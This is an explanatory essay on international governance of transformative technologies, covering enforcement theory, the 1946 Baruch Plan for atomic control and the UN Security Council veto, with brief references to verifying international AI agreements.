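# Can a single international body govern a transformative technology, and what limits do great powers place on such bodies?

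## What a global authority over a technology would have to do

International governance of technology consists of the treaties, organisations and national laws that states use to try to control how people develop and use a technology. There is no world government, and each of the 193 member states of the United Nations makes law for its own territory. When a technology has effects across borders, states either agree on common rules or have none. The lack of common rules does little harm for most inventions. The hard cases are transformative technologies, those that can change the balance of power, the economy or human safety on a world scale. Nuclear fission is the standard example, and many researchers now include artificial intelligence (AI).

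Proposals to place a transformative technology under one international body date from the first years of the atomic bomb, and AI has revived them. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. One of them, by Emery-Xu and colleagues, returns to the 1940s idea that an international organisation should control the dangerous part of the technology. Whether any such body could work depends heavily on the great powers, the states strong enough that others cannot force them to comply without unacceptable losses. Today these are mainly the United States and China, with Russia in military matters.

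### Four powers and the rule of consent

A global authority in the full sense would be able to make binding rules for states, inspect them, judge them and punish them, all without needing their agreement. A national government already has these four powers over a factory that discharges waste into a river. A legislature limits the discharge, an inspector takes samples, a court decides whether the samples prove a breach, and officials collect the fine, whether or not the owner agrees.

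Existing international bodies have much less power than a global authority over a technology would need. The Institute for Law & AI's *International AI Institutions* sorts possible models for an AI body into seven types, from panels that build scientific consensus to organisations that distribute benefits. One of the seven enforces standards or restrictions. Bodies that regulate usually only make rules and inspect. The International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN agency for air transport, adopts safety standards and audits how states apply them, but a state may notify the agency that its practice differs, and the agency cannot fine it.

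Judging disputes is less common. The International Court of Justice can hear a dispute between states only if both have accepted its legal authority over them. Few bodies can punish states. A state that wins a dispute at the World Trade Organization may get permission to raise tariffs against the loser, but how much this hurts the loser depends on the size of the winner's market. The UN Security Council can order sanctions against a state, but any of its five permanent members can veto them.

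These limits exist because states, unlike the factory owner, can choose whether to be bound. A treaty binds a state only if the state has agreed to it, and inspectors enter a country only with its government's consent. Many treaties also allow a party to leave after giving notice.

### The case for a single authority, and the case against

The best-known argument for going beyond consent is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). It compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, where a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. An atomic bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult to produce. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery had been enough. He hypothesises that at some level of technology, devastation at least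 as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population becomes extremely likely unless the world leaves its present "semi-anarchic" condition. In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from preparing mass destruction, nothing reliably makes states cooperate when their security is at stake, and human motives vary so widely that somebody will want to cause such devastation.

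One argument for a single authority is that one state's failure can defeat every other state's precautions. If a single release of an engineered pathogen could kill billions, a state that fails to police its laboratories, perhaps for a good reason such as protecting privacy, endangers all the others, much as a failed state does by sheltering pirates. A second argument applies when governments themselves are the danger. If a new weapon rewards whoever strikes first, each state has reason to acquire it, although all would be safer without it. A body able to prohibit the weapon and inspect everywhere would remove the problem. Bostrom doubts that states would agree voluntarily in time, because the Cold War superpowers both accepted that nuclear annihilation was possible, yet decades of effort produced only limited disarmament.

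All of this depends on Bostrom's hypothesis, and he calls its truth an open question. He also gives no verdict on whether the benefits of stronger global governance outweigh its dangers. The economist Robin Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, was sceptical that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way, and warned against relying too much on governance. Bostrom's argument supports having someone able to impose restraint, and he concedes that one sufficiently dominant superpower could do so. An international body needs a separate argument, presumably about fairness or about what the other great powers would tolerate.

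Bostrom also sets out much of the case against a world authority. It would be a single point of failure, because if a harmful ideology or a special interest captured it, no rival system might remain to show a better way. It would be further from ordinary people than national governments are, and might grow slow and bureaucratic. Its mistakes would also be harder to detect. When one country's regulator bans a useful drug, its neighbours' experience exposes the mistake, but a worldwide ban leaves no other country to compare with. The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case Against World Government* emphasises that people can leave a badly governed country but could not leave a world state.

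The classic form of this objection is Immanuel Kant's. In *Toward Perpetual Peace* (1795), he preferred separate states, even with the risk of war, to their fusion into a universal monarchy, because he thought laws lose their force as a government's range grows, ending in "a soulless despotism" that decays into anarchy. Scholars disagree about his reasons. Pauline Kleingeld reads him as opposing only the creation of a world state by violence. Fang (2024), in *Kant on the Despotic Danger of a World State*, argues that Kant feared the finished state, however it came about. On this reading, rulers without foreign rivals would have no need to leave people the freedom on which commerce and public enlightenment depend, and citizens would lose interest in government affairs so far from their daily lives. Another worry, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* traces to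 Rousseau, is that building such a government might do more harm than the government could ever repair. By contrast, Koenig-Archibugi's *The controversial case for a world government* holds that a world government may be both more plausible and more desirable than its critics suppose.

Kant objected to a state that governs everything. Much of his objection does not apply to an agency that licenses reactors, because it has neither an army nor a general power to legislate, but more of it applies as the agency gains powers. Bostrom's pathogen case would require continuous surveillance inside every country, and an agency able to compel the United States or China against its will would need more force than either country has. An authority weak enough to be safe may therefore be unable to bind the states that matter most.

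### When a state obeys

Economists have a simple account of when punishment deters. Stigler (1974), in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, built on work by Gary Becker and defined expected punishment, as a first approximation, as the probability of punishment times its size. A fine of $1,000 with a one-in-ten chance of conviction deters like a certain loss of $100. Applied to a treaty, the condition is

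p × S > g

where p is the chance that others detect a breach, S is the penalty that follows detection and g is the gain from cheating. A state complies when the left side is larger. The condition assumes that the cheat keeps the gain even after detection, as in Becker's original expression, and that it weighs gains and losses evenly.

Suppose a state gains 10 units by cheating and loses 40 if sanctions are imposed. A weak state cannot stop the sanctions. A second state can block them, with only a 2 per cent chance that they get through, so its expected loss from sanctions, S, is 0.8.

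| State and inspection | p | S | p × S | g | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak state, poor inspection | 0.2 | 40 | 8 | 10 | Cheats |
| Weak state, good inspection | 0.5 | 40 | 20 | 10 | Complies |
| Blocking state, good inspection | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 10 | Cheats |
| Blocking state, perfect inspection | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 10 | Cheats |

For the weak state, the break-even chance of detection is 10 ÷ 40, or 25 per cent, and spending on inspectors can raise the chance above that. For the blocking state, the same calculation gives 12.5, which is impossible because a probability cannot exceed 1. Even with perfect inspection, deterring the blocking state would require the chance that sanctions are approved to rise from 2 per cent to more than 25 per cent.

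Ikle (1960), in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, observed that the risk of detection will not deter a state unless it expects the consequences to outweigh its gains. He distinguished four responses to a violation: the reaction of world opinion, the political reaction of the injured country, military measures that restore the situation as it would have been without the agreement, and measures that go beyond restoration. The last distinction is important because if the injured side only cancels the cheat's gain, the penalty S equals the gain g, and the expected penalty p × S is less than g whenever detection is less than certain. As Roberts (2001) recalls in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*, Iklé condensed the problem into that question the following year.

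Much recent work on AI agreements leaves open how to enforce them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts enforcement outside its scope, and *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) treats detection as the end point. Both deal with verification, which means checking whether a state keeps its commitments, and so with the probability of detecting a violation. Verification is itself difficult because a rational cheat picks the route inspectors are least likely to detect. The chance of detection for a whole system is therefore roughly that of its weakest part, as *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) points out.

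The formula also ignores timing, and a penalty does little to deter cheating if it arrives after the cheat has won. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause in frontier AI, the most capable models at a given time, between a leading country and a follower. The computing power available to train and run models keeps growing during the pause, so a country that secretly breaks it needs less and less time to reach the frozen frontier. In Gan's example, the follower's catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start to 5.74 months after two years. With less warning, more monitoring is needed to deter a breach, and at month 18.9 the monitoring costs more than a country gains from the pause. That date depends on assumed values and is not a forecast.

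States nevertheless keep many rules that nobody could force on them. Thompson lists three incentives from the theory in Andrew Guzman's *How International Law Works* (2008): retaliation, reciprocity (the fear that others will stop cooperating) and reputation (the need to look trustworthy to future partners). Reputation and reciprocity add to S without any court or sanctions vote, and they affect great powers too. If a government wants the rule for its own reasons, as airlines and their passengers want common landing procedures, g may be zero or negative and compliance needs little policing.

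Reciprocity weakens as membership grows. *Reputational Capital and the International Criminal Court* (Opinio Juris, 2008) discusses Guzman's view that reciprocity and retaliation are not particularly effective in treaties among many states. In a two-party treaty, one state can answer a breach in kind, but in a treaty with a hundred parties, a state that stops complying in protest also injures the 98 that did nothing wrong. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes an AI agreement of this sort, in which special chips let states prove their compliance to one another. The likely response to a violation is that the other states stop complying too, but governments might well hesitate to do this because it would leave everyone in more danger.

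### Why a state with nothing to hide may refuse inspectors

Coe and Vaynman (2019) show in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that better inspection can prevent an agreement altogether. In their model, one state might arm in secret and another wants assurance that it has not. Inspection has to reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much about the inspected state's defences that the other state would do better to attack or to build up its own forces. An agreement is possible only if some level of openness meets both requirements. If inspection revealed only whether the state was complying, the two states could always reach an agreement, however strong the temptation to cheat, even with imperfect inspection.

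Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War is their starkest case. It had suspended its weapons of mass destruction programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors until the 2003 invasion. The office that had concealed the programmes also protected Saddam Hussein. The United States was trying to overthrow him, and the Central Intelligence Agency had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. Opening the office to inspectors would have helped prove Iraq's compliance, but it would also have helped Saddam's enemies kill him. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons.

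Between the world wars the great powers limited battleships, which spies could count in the shipyards, but failed to limit armies and aircraft, which would have required inspectors. Britain resisted inspection partly because it would have shown how low its stocks of war material had fallen. Limiting what inspectors see can ease this trade-off between verification and secrecy. In the 1980s the United States first demanded inspections of Soviet missile sites "anytime, anywhere", then realised that it could not accept the same inspections itself. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles succeeded with narrower access, including a sensor at a production plant that could identify a banned missile without revealing the design of permitted ones.

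Perhaps the best practical argument for an international inspectorate is that an independent monitor could report whether a state complies and keep everything else it learned secret. Coe and Vaynman accept that this would, in principle, remove the trade-off between verifying compliance and protecting military secrets, but both sides would have to trust the monitor to report cheating and to keep out the other side's spies. American intelligence infiltrated the inspections in Iraq even though the inspectors worked for a United Nations commission.

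### Five questions for each case

These arguments lead to five questions that apply to any attempt at global control, whether over uranium, embryos or computer chips.

1. Who makes the rules, and can a state escape them by withholding consent?
2. Who can inspect, and how much may the inspectors see?
3. Who can punish? This includes who decides that a breach has occurred, because a state that controls the verdict seldom needs to fear the sentence.
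4. Who is exempt, either in the text of the treaty or because no one can make the penalty stick?
5. Where can the activity go instead?

The last question concerns the relocation of research or production to places where the rule does not apply or nobody enforces it. Stigler remarked that a professional criminal chooses the locality with the best expected income and may move from area to area like a salesman. Companies and laboratories can lawfully make the same calculation, and a government outside a treaty may welcome them for the jobs and expertise they bring.

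## The Baruch Plan of 1946: an international owner for atomic energy

In 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, proposed that an international body should own or manage every dangerous atomic activity in the world. It was probably the most powerful technology authority ever proposed to governments. The plan was named after Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented it to the UN Atomic Energy Commission. The General Assembly had created the Commission that January, in its first resolution, to find ways to confine atomic energy to peaceful uses and eliminate atomic weapons. Its twelve members were Canada and the eleven states then on the Security Council.

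### Why the first American planners distrusted inspection

The plan began as a State Department study. Under Secretary of State Dean Acheson chaired the study's committee, and David Lilienthal, who ran a large public power agency, led its technical consultants. The most influential consultant was J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the bomb. The resulting Acheson–Lilienthal Report appeared in March 1946.

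The consultants rejected the obvious scheme, a ban on atomic weapons policed by inspectors, because most of the steps towards a bomb are also steps towards a power station. Both need uranium mines, refineries and reactors. If each country ran its own, inspectors would see much the same activity whatever the government intended, and would have to guess its motives. Los Alamos National Laboratory describes a further worry, that inspectors might not know enough to recognise new threats.

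The consultants therefore wanted to take the dangerous activities away from states. If only an international body may mine uranium, any national uranium mine is a violation, whatever its stated purpose. This raises the chance of detection in the earlier formula, because a breach is easy to recognise.

Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, describe how this body, the Atomic Development Authority, would have worked. It would have owned all mining, refining and production of fissionable material, the uranium and plutonium used in bombs and reactors. It would have taken over the American plants at Hanford and Oak Ridge, run its own reactors and done its own research, including on weapons. States could still have operated power plants, under licence and inspection, with fuel from the Authority.

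That fuel was a weak point. The consultants hoped to "denature" it by mixing in another isotope, a variant of the same element that chemical methods cannot separate, so that it would run a reactor but be very hard to use in a bomb. They admitted that a skilled state could undo the process. General Leslie Groves, who had led the wartime bomb project, and several scientists soon criticised the idea, and later experience has not supported it. The whole scheme rested on a division between safe and dangerous activities that was less firm than it looked.

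The report did not address punishment, and Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* describes this omission as intentional. Instead, the consultants wanted the Authority's plants spread among countries in a "strategic balance", so that if one government seized the plants on its soil, the others could seize theirs. In Iklé's terms, this would only have restored the balance, so the scheme relied on international ownership to make detection nearly certain.

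### Baruch's changes and the Soviet reply

President Truman chose Baruch largely because Congress and conservative opinion would accept him. Baruch did not want to be a "messenger boy" for somebody else's report, and the plan he presented on 14 June 1946 was harsher than the one he had been given. He demanded "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violators, which could include atomic attack, and he wanted to stop permanent members of the Security Council from vetoing it. He also left mining and refining to private industry, subject to licence or inspection. This brought back some of the difficulty the consultants had tried to remove, because inspectors would again have to watch mines that the international body did not own.

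Several Americans thought that removing the veto, so that no single state could block punishment, was beside the point. Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann argued that if a great power broke the treaty, cooperation in the United Nations would collapse anyway. Secretary of Commerce Henry Wallace added that the other parties would then be free to act as they saw fit, up to declaring war, without the Council's permission. Even without the veto, a Council vote could make punishment lawful but could not supply the force to carry it out.

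Removing the veto was also less even-handed than it looked. The United States and its friends dominated the Council, so a majority was unlikely to vote to punish Washington. The Soviet Union was usually outvoted there, and the veto was its only protection.

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied on 19 June by proposing a ban on atomic weapons. States would promise not to make or use them, and would destroy existing ones within three months of the treaty taking effect. Violation would be a crime against humanity, but each state would set the penalties in its own law, which in effect left a government to punish itself. Two committees under the Security Council would handle scientific exchange and compliance, and the veto would apply to both.

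| | Acheson–Lilienthal Report | Baruch Plan | Soviet plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mines and refineries | Authority owns them | Private industry runs them under licence or inspection | States keep them |
| Dangerous plants | Authority owns and runs them | Authority owns or manages them | States keep them but may not make weapons |
| Punishment | Not specified | Swift penalties, possibly military | Each state's own law |
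| Security Council veto | Not specified | No veto over punishment | Veto applies |
| American bombs | Handed over at the end, fate unclear | Eliminated at the end | Destroyed within three months |

### Who goes first

The order of steps was harder to settle than the veto. Baruch wanted a survey of raw materials first, then working controls, and American disarmament last. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2005), the United States would have guaranteed the elimination of its whole stockpile once the Authority could ensure that no other state was able to build a bomb.

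If this process had broken down halfway, the Soviet Union would have disclosed its uranium deposits and atomic plants, while the United States would still have had its bombs and would have known where to drop them. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto", because the United States could have walked away after the early stages and lost little. Wallace made the same complaint to Truman in July 1946. He argued that the Soviet Union held only two cards, American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium and thorium, and that Baruch was asking to see both before deciding whether to play. The Soviet newspaper *Pravda* asked why the Americans should go on making bombs through most of the process.

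The Soviet sequence would have left the United States exposed, because it would have had to destroy its bombs before any inspector entered a Soviet plant. If Moscow had then delayed inspection, a secret Soviet programme might have produced the only atomic bombs in the world. OSTI's *international control*, a history from the US Department of Energy, explains that American officials saw Soviet troops as a threat to Europe while their own conventional forces were rapidly going home, and would not give up the atomic deterrent without adequate controls.

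Of these two risks, the American one was easier to reverse. If the United States destroyed its bombs, it would still have its engineers and, under the Soviet plan, its plants, so it could rebuild. The Soviet Union could not undo the disclosure of where its mines were. That gives the Soviet complaint some force, although it is hard to imagine any American president risking Western Europe on how quickly the United States could rebuild its bombs.

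Soviet-bloc diplomats first defended prohibition as common sense. Dmitry Manuilsky of Ukraine, which had its own UN seat, asked his colleagues at the UN Security Council's *325th Meeting* (1948) to imagine that Chicago wanted to stop the slaughter of cattle. The city would ban slaughter and enforce the ban, he argued, and only the butchers would propose starting with control of the ore used to make their knives. He added that when governments had discussed banning chemical warfare, nobody had thought of first controlling the chemical industry's raw materials. That example did little to help his case, since the 1925 ban on using poison gas had no inspectors. The consultants had also chosen to control ore because inspectors can observe mining, whereas they cannot observe what a government intends.

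Soviet proposals did change somewhat. In October 1946 Dmitry Skobeltsyn, a physicist advising the Soviet delegation, warned Moscow that the Soviet Union appeared to oppose verification altogether. According to the historian David Holloway's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, a Wilson Center piece that draws on Stalin's papers, Stalin approved a proposal in November for permanent international control with special inspection bodies, provided that they operated within the Security Council system, where he had a veto. By 1948 the Soviet Union was offering two conventions, one on prohibition and one on control, that states would sign and bring into force at the same time.

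Even with simultaneous treaties, one side would still have gone first, because a government can dismantle a small stock of bombs much faster than anyone can set up an inspectorate across the Soviet Union. A speaker in a later UN General Assembly debate objected that the Soviet approach had no effective means of enforcing the prohibition.

Smaller matched steps might have reduced the exposure, but both sides would have had to agree on what each step was worth, and secrecy made that almost impossible. One American war plan of January 1946 assumed 196 bombs when the country had about seven, and revealing how few it had would itself have been a large concession. Inspections thorough enough to reassure Washington would also have helped it plan an attack on Soviet plants, which is the trade-off that Coe and Vaynman describe.

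### The votes of 1946 and 1948

On 30 December 1946, the Soviet Union abstained when the Atomic Energy Commission voted on a report to the Security Council, although popular accounts often say that it vetoed the Baruch Plan that month. The report recommended a treaty establishing a strong system of control and inspection, free from the veto. The Australian Delegation, United Nations (1946), cabled home that evening that the Commission had approved the report by 10 votes to none, with Poland also abstaining. The abstentions did not block the report, which went to the Council the next day. Zaidi and Dafoe place this vote in the Security Council and treat the abstentions as an effective veto, but the cable shows that it took place in the Commission.

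A news report of the time, reproduced in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*, presented the veto over punishment as the only major disagreement. The Australian cable gives a less hopeful account, in which Gromyko also objected that the control system would be outside the Security Council and that prohibition should come first. He wanted the Commission to go through Baruch's proposals again item by item instead of discussing the draft. The Australians complained that this would throw away six months' work.

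In March 1947 the Security Council sent the matter back to the Commission. The Commission issued two more reports, and in the last, in May 1948, it admitted deadlock and recommended suspending the talks.

The actual Soviet veto came on 22 June 1948. The United States had asked the Security Council to approve the main findings and proposals of the three reports. Nine members voted in favour, and the Soviet Union and Ukraine voted against. Canada then proposed simply sending the reports to the General Assembly. Gromyko argued that even this was a substantive matter and so open to a veto, but he abstained, and the resolution passed by 9 votes to none.

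American diplomats had expected to lose the vote. *The Secretary of State to the United States Representative*, a State Department telegram sent that month, called a favourable Soviet vote "unlikely" and set out what to do after a veto. Washington wanted the debate finished before July, when Ukraine and then the Soviet Union would chair the Council. One stated aim was to draw the world's attention to the Soviet refusal.

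The majority's plan required a treaty, which the Soviet Union was free not to join, so the veto did not decide the outcome. If Gromyko had abstained in June 1948, the resolution would have passed, but the Soviet Union would still have kept control of its uranium.

The UN General Assembly endorsed the majority plan on 4 November 1948 by 40 votes to 6, but could not impose it. At the Assembly's *157th plenary meeting* (1948), the Yugoslav delegate predicted that the agency would become "a vast international espionage centre" under American control, while the United States kept its bombs. The Commission stopped meeting in July 1949. On 29 August the Soviet Union exploded its first atomic bomb, and Truman announced the explosion on 23 September.

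### Why it failed

Stalin's determination to have the bomb would probably have been enough on its own to defeat the plan. He had ordered a crash programme in August 1945, right after Hiroshima, and he opposed foreign inspections on Soviet soil. Holloway sees no sign in the documents that Stalin thought an agreement possible or desirable, and believes Stalin negotiated partly to deny the United States any political gain from its monopoly. Gromyko, who was there, said he was certain that Stalin would not have given up his own bomb, though he was recalling events from forty years earlier. He also said Stalin knew that Truman would not give up his.

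The American record supports that second remark. Truman seems to have been interested in international control in early 1946, but he lost interest by mid-year as he came to see Soviet policy as aggressive. Baruch and his advisers regarded their plan as the most the United States could safely offer. They preferred no agreement to a weaker one, because without an agreement the country would keep its lead. Historians disagree about how cynical this was. Shane Maddock raises the possibility that Baruch designed an "obvious propaganda ploy". Zaidi and Dafoe, who rely heavily on Gregg Herken's history of the period, think Baruch was weakly committed at best but that the consultants who wrote the original report sincerely believed it could work.

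Poor design also contributed to the plan's failure. *The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972), a study for the US Congress, criticises American negotiators for relying too much on a technical scheme and paying too little attention to what the Soviet Union needed. The survey-first order is the clearest example. Baruch also told the American public so often that the veto issue was essential that he left himself little room to compromise on it.

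Secrecy was harmful mainly inside the American government. Groves usually said that the Soviet Union would need twenty years to build a bomb. His confidence rested partly on an effort to buy up the world's high-grade uranium. He could not disclose that effort, so others could not easily challenge his estimate. Two science advisers, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, had warned in September 1944 that another country could catch up in about four years. Their estimate was much more accurate, and an administration that believed it might have felt more urgency.

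Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the failure was "overdetermined", meaning that several causes were each enough to produce it. They argue that clearer policymaking would not have rescued the plan, and that agreement would have needed something like Stalin's death in 1945 or a Soviet Union content to be the junior power. They warn that this is a single case, and that the Soviet side is less well documented than the American. Their verdict seems right for 1946. But because Stalin and Truman would probably have refused even a well-designed plan, the failure is poor evidence that international ownership cannot work between states that want an agreement.

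### When one state is ahead

The case is more informative about bargaining while one state leads. Only the United States had the bombs and the plants, so only it could make a large visible sacrifice, and it naturally proposed to do so as the final step. To Moscow, that timetable looked like a way to freeze the American lead, and catching up seemed the surest response. Hatz reports that Boudreaux and colleagues apply this lesson to AI, arguing that rivals are unlikely to see a proposal that locks in one country's advantage as fair.

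The United States also could not impose its terms. Some American generals favoured force to stop the Soviet programme, and in 1949 the military analyst George Eliot proposed an ultimatum that the Soviet Union accept the Baruch Plan or face atomic attack on its atomic facilities. Washington never tried it. The public was tired of war, intelligence on Soviet plants was poor, and a strike would probably have led to the occupation of much of Europe. The United States had only 13 bombs at the end of 1947 and about 50 a year later. To impose its terms, Bostrom's dominant superpower would need much more than a monopoly on the key weapon.

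Zaidi and Dafoe suggest that the two countries might have reached a bargain more easily if they had been equal in both nuclear and conventional forces, because each could then have given up the same thing at the same time. This gives the state that is behind a reason to delay agreement until it catches up. Delay also makes disarmament a larger task, since a treaty would have had to account for about seven bombs at the start of 1946 and more than 10,000 by 1959.

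## The UN Security Council: why it cannot act against its own permanent members

When Baruch asked in 1946 that no state be able to veto punishment, he wanted an exception to the United Nations Charter, which the same governments had signed in June 1945. The Charter gave the Security Council power to order sanctions and war, but it let each of the five permanent members veto any such order. Those members are China, France, Russia (originally the Soviet Union), the United Kingdom and the United States. The Council now has ten other members, which serve two-year terms and have no veto.

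### What the Charter lets the Council do

Most UN bodies can only make recommendations, but the Council can make binding decisions. Under Article 25, every state that joins the UN agrees to carry out the Council's decisions, including those it later objects to. Article 39 lets the Council determine that there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. It can then order other states to cut off trade, transport and communications under Article 41, and use armed force under Article 42. It can also treat a weapons programme as a threat to the peace even if the state concerned never joined the treaty banning the weapon.

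Article 27(3) of the UN Charter gives permanent members a veto, although it does not use the word. Non-procedural decisions need nine of the fifteen votes, including "the concurring votes of the permanent members". In practice, a permanent member can block a decision only by voting against it. In June 1950, the Council was able to authorise help for South Korea because the Soviet Union was absent, in a boycott over who should hold China's seat that lasted until August.

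Two other Charter articles protect the permanent members. Under Article 94(2), a state that wins a case at the International Court of Justice can ask the Council to enforce the judgment, but a permanent member can veto the enforcement. Article 108 allows amendments to the Charter only if two-thirds of UN members ratify them, including all five permanent members, so none of the five can lose its veto without its consent.

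The Charter contains one rule against judging one's own case. A party to a dispute must abstain when the Council votes under Chapter VI, which covers peaceful settlement. The rule does not apply to Chapter VII, under which the Council can impose sanctions or authorize force. A permanent member accused of aggression must therefore abstain when the Council votes on recommending a settlement, but it may vote on sanctions or force against itself.

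Permanent members have largely stopped observing even this narrow duty to abstain. *Living with the Veto* (2026), by the research organisation Security Council Report, cites eight cases of compliance between 1946 and 1951 and sixteen failures to comply between 1952 and 1990. When Russia voted in 2014 on a draft resolution about its own planned referendum in Crimea, no other Council member objected that it should have abstained. The other permanent members may have kept quiet to protect their own votes in future disputes.

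### Why the founders accepted it

The drafters of the UN Charter wanted to avoid the fate of the UN's predecessor, the League of Nations. Any member of the League's Council could block action, which often left the Council deadlocked, and the United States never joined the League. The drafters wanted fewer states to have a veto and more great powers to be members. President Truman later wrote that the US Senate would have rejected any arrangement without a veto.

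The great powers also worried about war. They would supply most of the troops for any enforcement, and none of them would let a majority send its soldiers into battle without its consent. In a joint statement at the founding conference in San Francisco, the sponsoring governments argued that they could not be expected to act on "a decision in which they had not concurred". If the UN had authorized force against one of them, the result would have been a war between great powers.

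Smaller states objected that the veto contradicted the equality of sovereign states, and that a fixed list of permanent members would not adapt as power shifted. Many also wanted no veto over the peaceful settlement of disputes. Tom Connally, a US senator in the American delegation, told them that if they went home and reported that they had defeated the veto, they would also have to report that they had torn up the Charter, and then he tore up his copy of the draft.

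The fear of war is a good argument for a veto over military action, and perhaps over severe sanctions, but a much weaker one for a veto over admitting new UN members or requesting that a state obey a court. The great powers got the broad veto because they could refuse to create the UN without it.

### Nicaragua, Ukraine and weapons in orbit

Each of the following drafts had the nine votes it needed and failed because one permanent member voted against it.

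| Date | What the draft asked for | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 July 1986 | Compliance with the World Court's judgment on Nicaragua | 11 | 1 (United States) | 3 |
| 28 October 1986 | The same | 11 | 1 (United States) | 3 |
| 25 February 2022 | Russian withdrawal from Ukraine | 11 | 1 (Russia) | 3 |
| 24 April 2024 | No nuclear weapons in orbit | 13 | 1 (Russia) | 1 |

In the 1980s the United States trained and armed the Contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's left-wing government, and the Central Intelligence Agency had mines laid in Nicaraguan harbours. Nicaragua sued at the International Court of Justice in 1984. The United States argued that the Court had no authority over the case, lost that argument, and stopped taking part. On 27 June 1986 the judges held by 12 votes to 3 that American support for the Contras was an unlawful intervention. They ordered the United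 States to stop and to pay compensation.

Nicaragua then turned to the Council. *Security Council*, the list of vetoes kept by the UN's Dag Hammarskjöld Library, shows that the United States had already vetoed drafts on Nicaraguan complaints in 1982, 1984 and 1985, and that it also vetoed the two calls for compliance. On a literal reading, the duty to abstain did not apply, because Article 94 is outside Chapter VI. The General Assembly, in which every UN member has one vote, called for compliance that November by 94 votes to 3, with 47 abstentions. Although an independent court had found the United States in breach and ordered it to pay, it never paid, and a new Nicaraguan government dropped the claim in 1991.

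Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022. The next day, it vetoed a draft resolution deploring the invasion. Russia's ambassador chaired the meeting because Russia held the Council's rotating presidency. China, India and the United Arab Emirates abstained. Norway objected that Russia, as a party to the dispute, should have abstained "in the spirit of the Charter".

The draft contained no sanctions. Governments that wanted to punish Russia, mainly the United States, European countries and their allies, imposed sanctions under their own laws. These hurt Russia, but China and India could keep buying its oil. Sanctions ordered by the Council would have bound them too, so the veto limited how large the penalty could become.

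The 2024 vote concerned a technology directly. That February, American officials said Russia was developing a nuclear weapon for use against satellites, which Russia denied. A nuclear explosion in orbit could disable satellites belonging to many countries. The United States and Japan proposed a resolution affirming that states must not place nuclear weapons in orbit, a duty Russia had already accepted in the Outer Space Treaty of 1967. The resolution also went further than the treaty by calling on states not to develop weapons designed to be placed in orbit.

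Russia objected that the draft did not cover other weapons in space. Russia and China proposed an amendment to ban all weapons in space, which received 7 votes for and 7 against, two short of the nine it needed. China abstained on the main text. The United States has long argued that nobody could verify such a broad ban. As in 1946, each side preferred the rule that would restrict its rival more.

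This veto had little legal effect, because Russia remained bound by the 1967 treaty and the draft provided for neither inspectors nor penalties. But it showed how little the Council can do about a new weapon, since a permanent member refused even to restate a promise it said it was keeping.

### What the General Assembly can do instead

In November 1950 the Assembly adopted a resolution called "Uniting for Peace" to get around Soviet vetoes during the Korean War. The resolution lets the Assembly meet at short notice and recommend collective measures, including armed force, when disagreement among the permanent members stops the Council from acting. The Council can refer a matter to the Assembly by a procedural vote, which no permanent member can veto. The Council has done so eight times, according to Security Council Report, and the Assembly has used the procedure on its own initiative five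 times.

The General Assembly has made only one recommendation on the use of force, in February 1951, when it asked states to assist the UN operation in Korea. That operation was already under way, and scholars disagree about whether the recommendation added anything to the Security Council's earlier decisions.

Ukraine is a good test of the procedure because the Assembly's majority against Russia was so large. The Council referred the invasion to the Assembly within days, despite Russia's vote against, and on 2 March 2022 the Assembly deplored it by 141 votes to 5, with 35 abstentions, but Russian troops stayed. In November the Assembly recommended creating a register of the damage Russia had caused, and the Council of Europe, a separate organisation of European states, set one up in May 2023. The register records claims for compensation but cannot make Russia pay them.

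Since April 2022 the Assembly has also held a debate within ten working days of a veto, unless it is already discussing the matter in an emergency session. Liechtenstein led this initiative, and the United States, Britain and France were among its 83 sponsors. A state that casts a veto does not have to explain itself, but every state that had cast one under this system by March 2026 chose to speak. The publicity does not seem to be a strong deterrent, since permanent members blocked seven drafts in 2024, the most since 1986. After the debate on a September 2026 veto over Iran, Global Issues' *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran* (2026) quoted the Assembly's president, Khalilur Rahman, as saying that the debates "cannot substitute" for effective Council action.

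### Did the UN make Britain and France leave Suez?

The best counterexample is the Suez crisis of 1956, when two permanent members withdrew. Egypt had nationalised the Suez Canal in July. Israel invaded Egypt on 29 October under a secret plan with Britain and France, giving them a pretext to intervene. The next day Britain and France vetoed two drafts calling for Israel to withdraw. The Council then referred the matter to the Assembly, which met in its first emergency session under Uniting for Peace. On 2 November the Assembly voted 64 to 5 to call for a ceasefire and withdrawal.

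The resolution did not stop British and French paratroopers from landing three days after that vote. The forces halted on the night of 6 November and had left Egypt by 22 December. Between those dates, Britain came close to running out of money to defend the pound. Its gold and dollar reserves fell by about $280 million in November, and with the canal closed it also needed American oil. The United States would not support a loan from the International Monetary Fund (IMF) until Britain agreed to leave. Britain announced its withdrawal on 3 December, and a week later the IMF approved a package of about $1.3 billion.

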